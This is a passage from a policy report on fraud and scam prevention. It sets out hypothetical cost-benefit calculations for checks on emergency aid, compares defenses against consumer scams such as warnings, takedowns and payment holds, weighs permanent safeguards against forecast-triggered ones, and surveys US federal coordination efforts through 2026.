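A hypothetical program shows how these costs compare with the savings. It receives a million applications for a $2,000 payment. A check flags 60% of the false applications and 4% of the honest ones, and staff review each flagged application at a cost of $50 per review. They identify the false applications correctly, but the honest applicants who were flagged have to wait, which costs each of them $100 a week in late fees and borrowing. One in 20 of them gives up and loses the $2,000.

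| Situation | Losses avoided | Harm to honest applicants | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of applications false, three-week wait | $60.0 million | $15.2 million | $3.4 million | $41.4 million |
| Same, but half of the stopped fraud moves elsewhere | $30.0 million | $15.2 million | $3.4 million | $11.4 million |
| 1% of applications false, three-week wait | $12.0 million | $15.8 million | $2.3 million | −$6.1 million |
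| 1% of applications false, one-week wait | $12.0 million | $7.9 million | $2.3 million | $1.8 million |

The check is clearly worthwhile when one application in 20 is false, but when only one in 100 is, it does more harm than good unless staff can review cases quickly. A program that plans to add checks in an emergency should also plan for enough reviewers. PRAC's test would have flagged about 1.4 million Social Security numbers. Clearing them would take 280 people a full working year if each cleared 20 cases a day.

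The saving in the second row depends on whose budget is measured. A state that drives fraudsters to its neighbor saves the full $60 million, even if the country saves only half of that. State officials said criminals moved between states this way during the pandemic, though nobody has measured how much of the fraud moved. This is a good reason to introduce the same check everywhere at once, which also keeps fraudsters from seeking out the weakest program.

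### Stopping consumer scams

No single office can screen what people pay to online shops, so defenders against consumer scams have to warn buyers, pressure sellers, remove websites and ads, or slow payments. The published figures mostly count these actions, not the losses they prevented. In a fairly simple trial, a bank could show a warning to a random half of the customers about to pay a new seller, then compare how much each half lost to scams.

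**Public warnings** are cheap and can go out within a day. Complaints about undelivered orders kept climbing after the FTC's coronavirus warnings in early 2020, but there might have been more victims without them. A warning can help only people who see it before they pay, and a vague message about coronavirus scams may not have made anyone more cautious about ordering a puppy.

**Warning letters** put pressure on sellers. The FTC sent more than 350 of them during the pandemic, and most recipients complied. This is good evidence that letters change what identifiable companies say in their ads, but not that they reduce fraud losses. Companies that respond to letters usually have a business to protect. The operators of the fake Clorox and Lysol shops gave the address of Little Tikes, a toy company, so a letter would not have reached them.

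**Removing websites** works on sellers who ignore letters, but they can often open another site. If a host takes three days to remove a fake shop and the scammers need one day to replace it, repeated removals make them lose only a quarter of their selling time. If removal took one day, they would lose half. Britain removed hundreds of fake coronavirus shops in early 2020, but shopping fraud was still above its forecast level in May. Removal may help more when it happens before anyone is defrauded. GAO describes fake state emergency websites that received no known donations before they were removed.

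Removing ads could be more effective than removing the shops they lead to, since a shop without visitors earns nothing. Advertising platforms have less reason to act in the United States than in some other countries. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore can potentially hold technology, telecommunications or financial companies liable for failing to protect consumers from scams, according to ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026), but the United States hasn't gone that far.

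**Delaying a payment** gives the victim, or a relative, time to recognize the scam. Schoeff (2026) reports in *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* that the House voted 414–2 in June 2026 for a bill that would write existing guidance on mutual funds into law. The bill would let the funds postpone a sale if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting an elderly or disabled customer. The vote shows that the idea is popular but is not evidence that it works.

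Delays make more sense for large payments than small ones. If holding a payment costs the bank and customer $5 in time and trouble, and one hold in 100 stops a scam, each hold saves an average of $100 on a $10,000 payment but only 60 cents on a $60 payment. Holds could therefore help against investment scams, but would be a poor defense against most fake mask shops.

The best national figure on outcomes comes from Australia, which set up a National Anti-Scam Centre to bring together government, police, companies and consumer groups. The Australian government credits the centre with a 13.1% fall in reported scam losses between 2022 and 2023, according to Bagdoyan. This is encouraging, particularly as losses reported to the FBI rose over roughly the same period. But the Australian figure compares only two years, and a few large investment losses can move a national total. It also doesn't show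 whether warnings, removals or better cooperation made the difference.

Preventing scams matters because victims rarely get their money back. According to ABC News, Americans reported nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses to the FBI in 2025, and the FBI returned $336 million to scam victims that year, equal to about 2% of the reported losses. Other agencies also returned money, but their figures cover other kinds of fraud or different periods. In October 2026, Kate Griffin of the Aspen Institute, a research organization, said that US efforts had made important progress but hadn't yet reduced the number of victims.

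### When to leave a safeguard switched on

A check that is always on costs money in quiet years but doesn't depend on anyone predicting a wave. Suppose a check costs $10 million a year to run, and a wave costs $500 million without it. If the check prevents 27% of the loss, as identity verification did for payments to suspicious debit cards during the pandemic, it saves $135 million per wave. With one wave every five years, it saves an average of $27 million a year, or $17 million after the cost of running it.

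Now suppose officials switch the check on for a year only when a forecast warns of a wave. The forecast predicts half of the waves and produces one false alarm for each correct one. Even when it is right, 40% of the money has gone before the check starts. The savings fall to $40.5 million per wave, and after paying for the check in the years with alarms, the net gain is only $6.1 million a year.

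The forecast does better than the permanent check when waves are rare. With one wave every 20 years, the permanent check loses an average of $3.3 million a year, while the forecast gains $1.5 million. On these assumptions, the permanent check is the better choice if waves come more than about once a decade. With better forecasts, waves would have to come more often than that for the permanent check to be the better choice, but nobody has yet tested forecasts of fraud waves fairly.

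Permanent safeguards are preferable for emergency aid mainly because the money goes out so quickly. PPP lent almost half of its money within two weeks, and few agencies could buy, test and introduce a new identity check in that time. The SSA took less than a week to check PRAC's sample, but negotiating an agreement to share the data can take much longer. PRAC therefore wants programs to sign these agreements before the next disaster and to collect dates of birth on every application. It also recommends keeping applicants' IP addresses and involving inspectors general while agencies are still designing a program.

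Officials can also limit how much they pay on unverified claims. States could have paid new unemployment claimants for the current week immediately but held any backdated money until they confirmed the applicant's identity. A false claim in July 2020 that took four weeks to detect would then have cost about $3,300 instead of $14,000 or more. Honest applicants would have received some money right away, although those who had been out of work for months would have waited longer for the rest. Minnesota could similarly have capped what a new housing provider could bill before someone visited its office.

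Forecasts would still be useful for measures that can't run all the time. A regulator can't warn the public about every possible scam, and a benefits office can't keep hundreds of extra reviewers on staff for years. A storm warning or the opening date of a new program is enough reason to prepare public warnings and arrange for extra reviewers, even without an estimate of how much fraud will follow.

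### Thirteen agencies

Bagdoyan counted at least 13 federal agencies that work against consumer scams, mostly independently of one another. GAO found no government-wide strategy, and none of the 13 agencies knew of one.

In April 2025, GAO recommended that the FBI lead the development of a strategy, and the FBI agreed. That October, it outlined plans for an interagency working group, changes to laws and regulations, cooperation with companies, and more funding. FTC officials told GAO that a strategy could help because no agency has jurisdiction over every kind of fraud. Treasury officials were more doubtful, warning that overlapping responsibilities could make a fully coordinated strategy difficult.

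The closest thing to a strategy since then is an executive order President Trump signed on March 6, 2026, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 120 days to write an action plan and called for a new unit to coordinate federal work against foreign criminal groups. In November, federal officials launched a Threat Disruption Center to stop victims' money from reaching such groups, according to *Feds launch Threat Disruption Center to cut off scam money* (J News Network, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) reports that its prosecutors have taken action in more than 400 cases since the order.

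These efforts could reach some of the organized groups behind consumer scams, including the compounds in Southeast Asia. They are much less useful against a dishonest local roofing contractor or an American company that takes orders for masks it doesn't have. Responsibility for false claims on public programs still lies largely with other bodies, such as the National Fraud Detection Center and the Treasury.

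Congressional Democrats on the Joint Economic Committee concluded in October 2026 that the government's response to scams was still fragmented and that its partnerships with companies were voluntary. Several proposals in Congress would coordinate this work. A House bill would create a task force of several agencies (Bracken, 2026, *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*). In November, Senator Katie Britt introduced a bill for a National Office for Scam and Fraud Prevention in the White House, which would coordinate federal agencies, states and companies. Schoeff reports that it was unclear whether the Senate would act on Britt's bill before the end of the year.

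Britt's office would also write a shared "lexicon of fraud" for federal law enforcement agencies. GAO had already recommended a common definition of scams and a single estimate of how many people they affect, but the FBI disagreed with both. Without a common definition and estimate, the government will have trouble telling whether any new strategy has reduced fraud.
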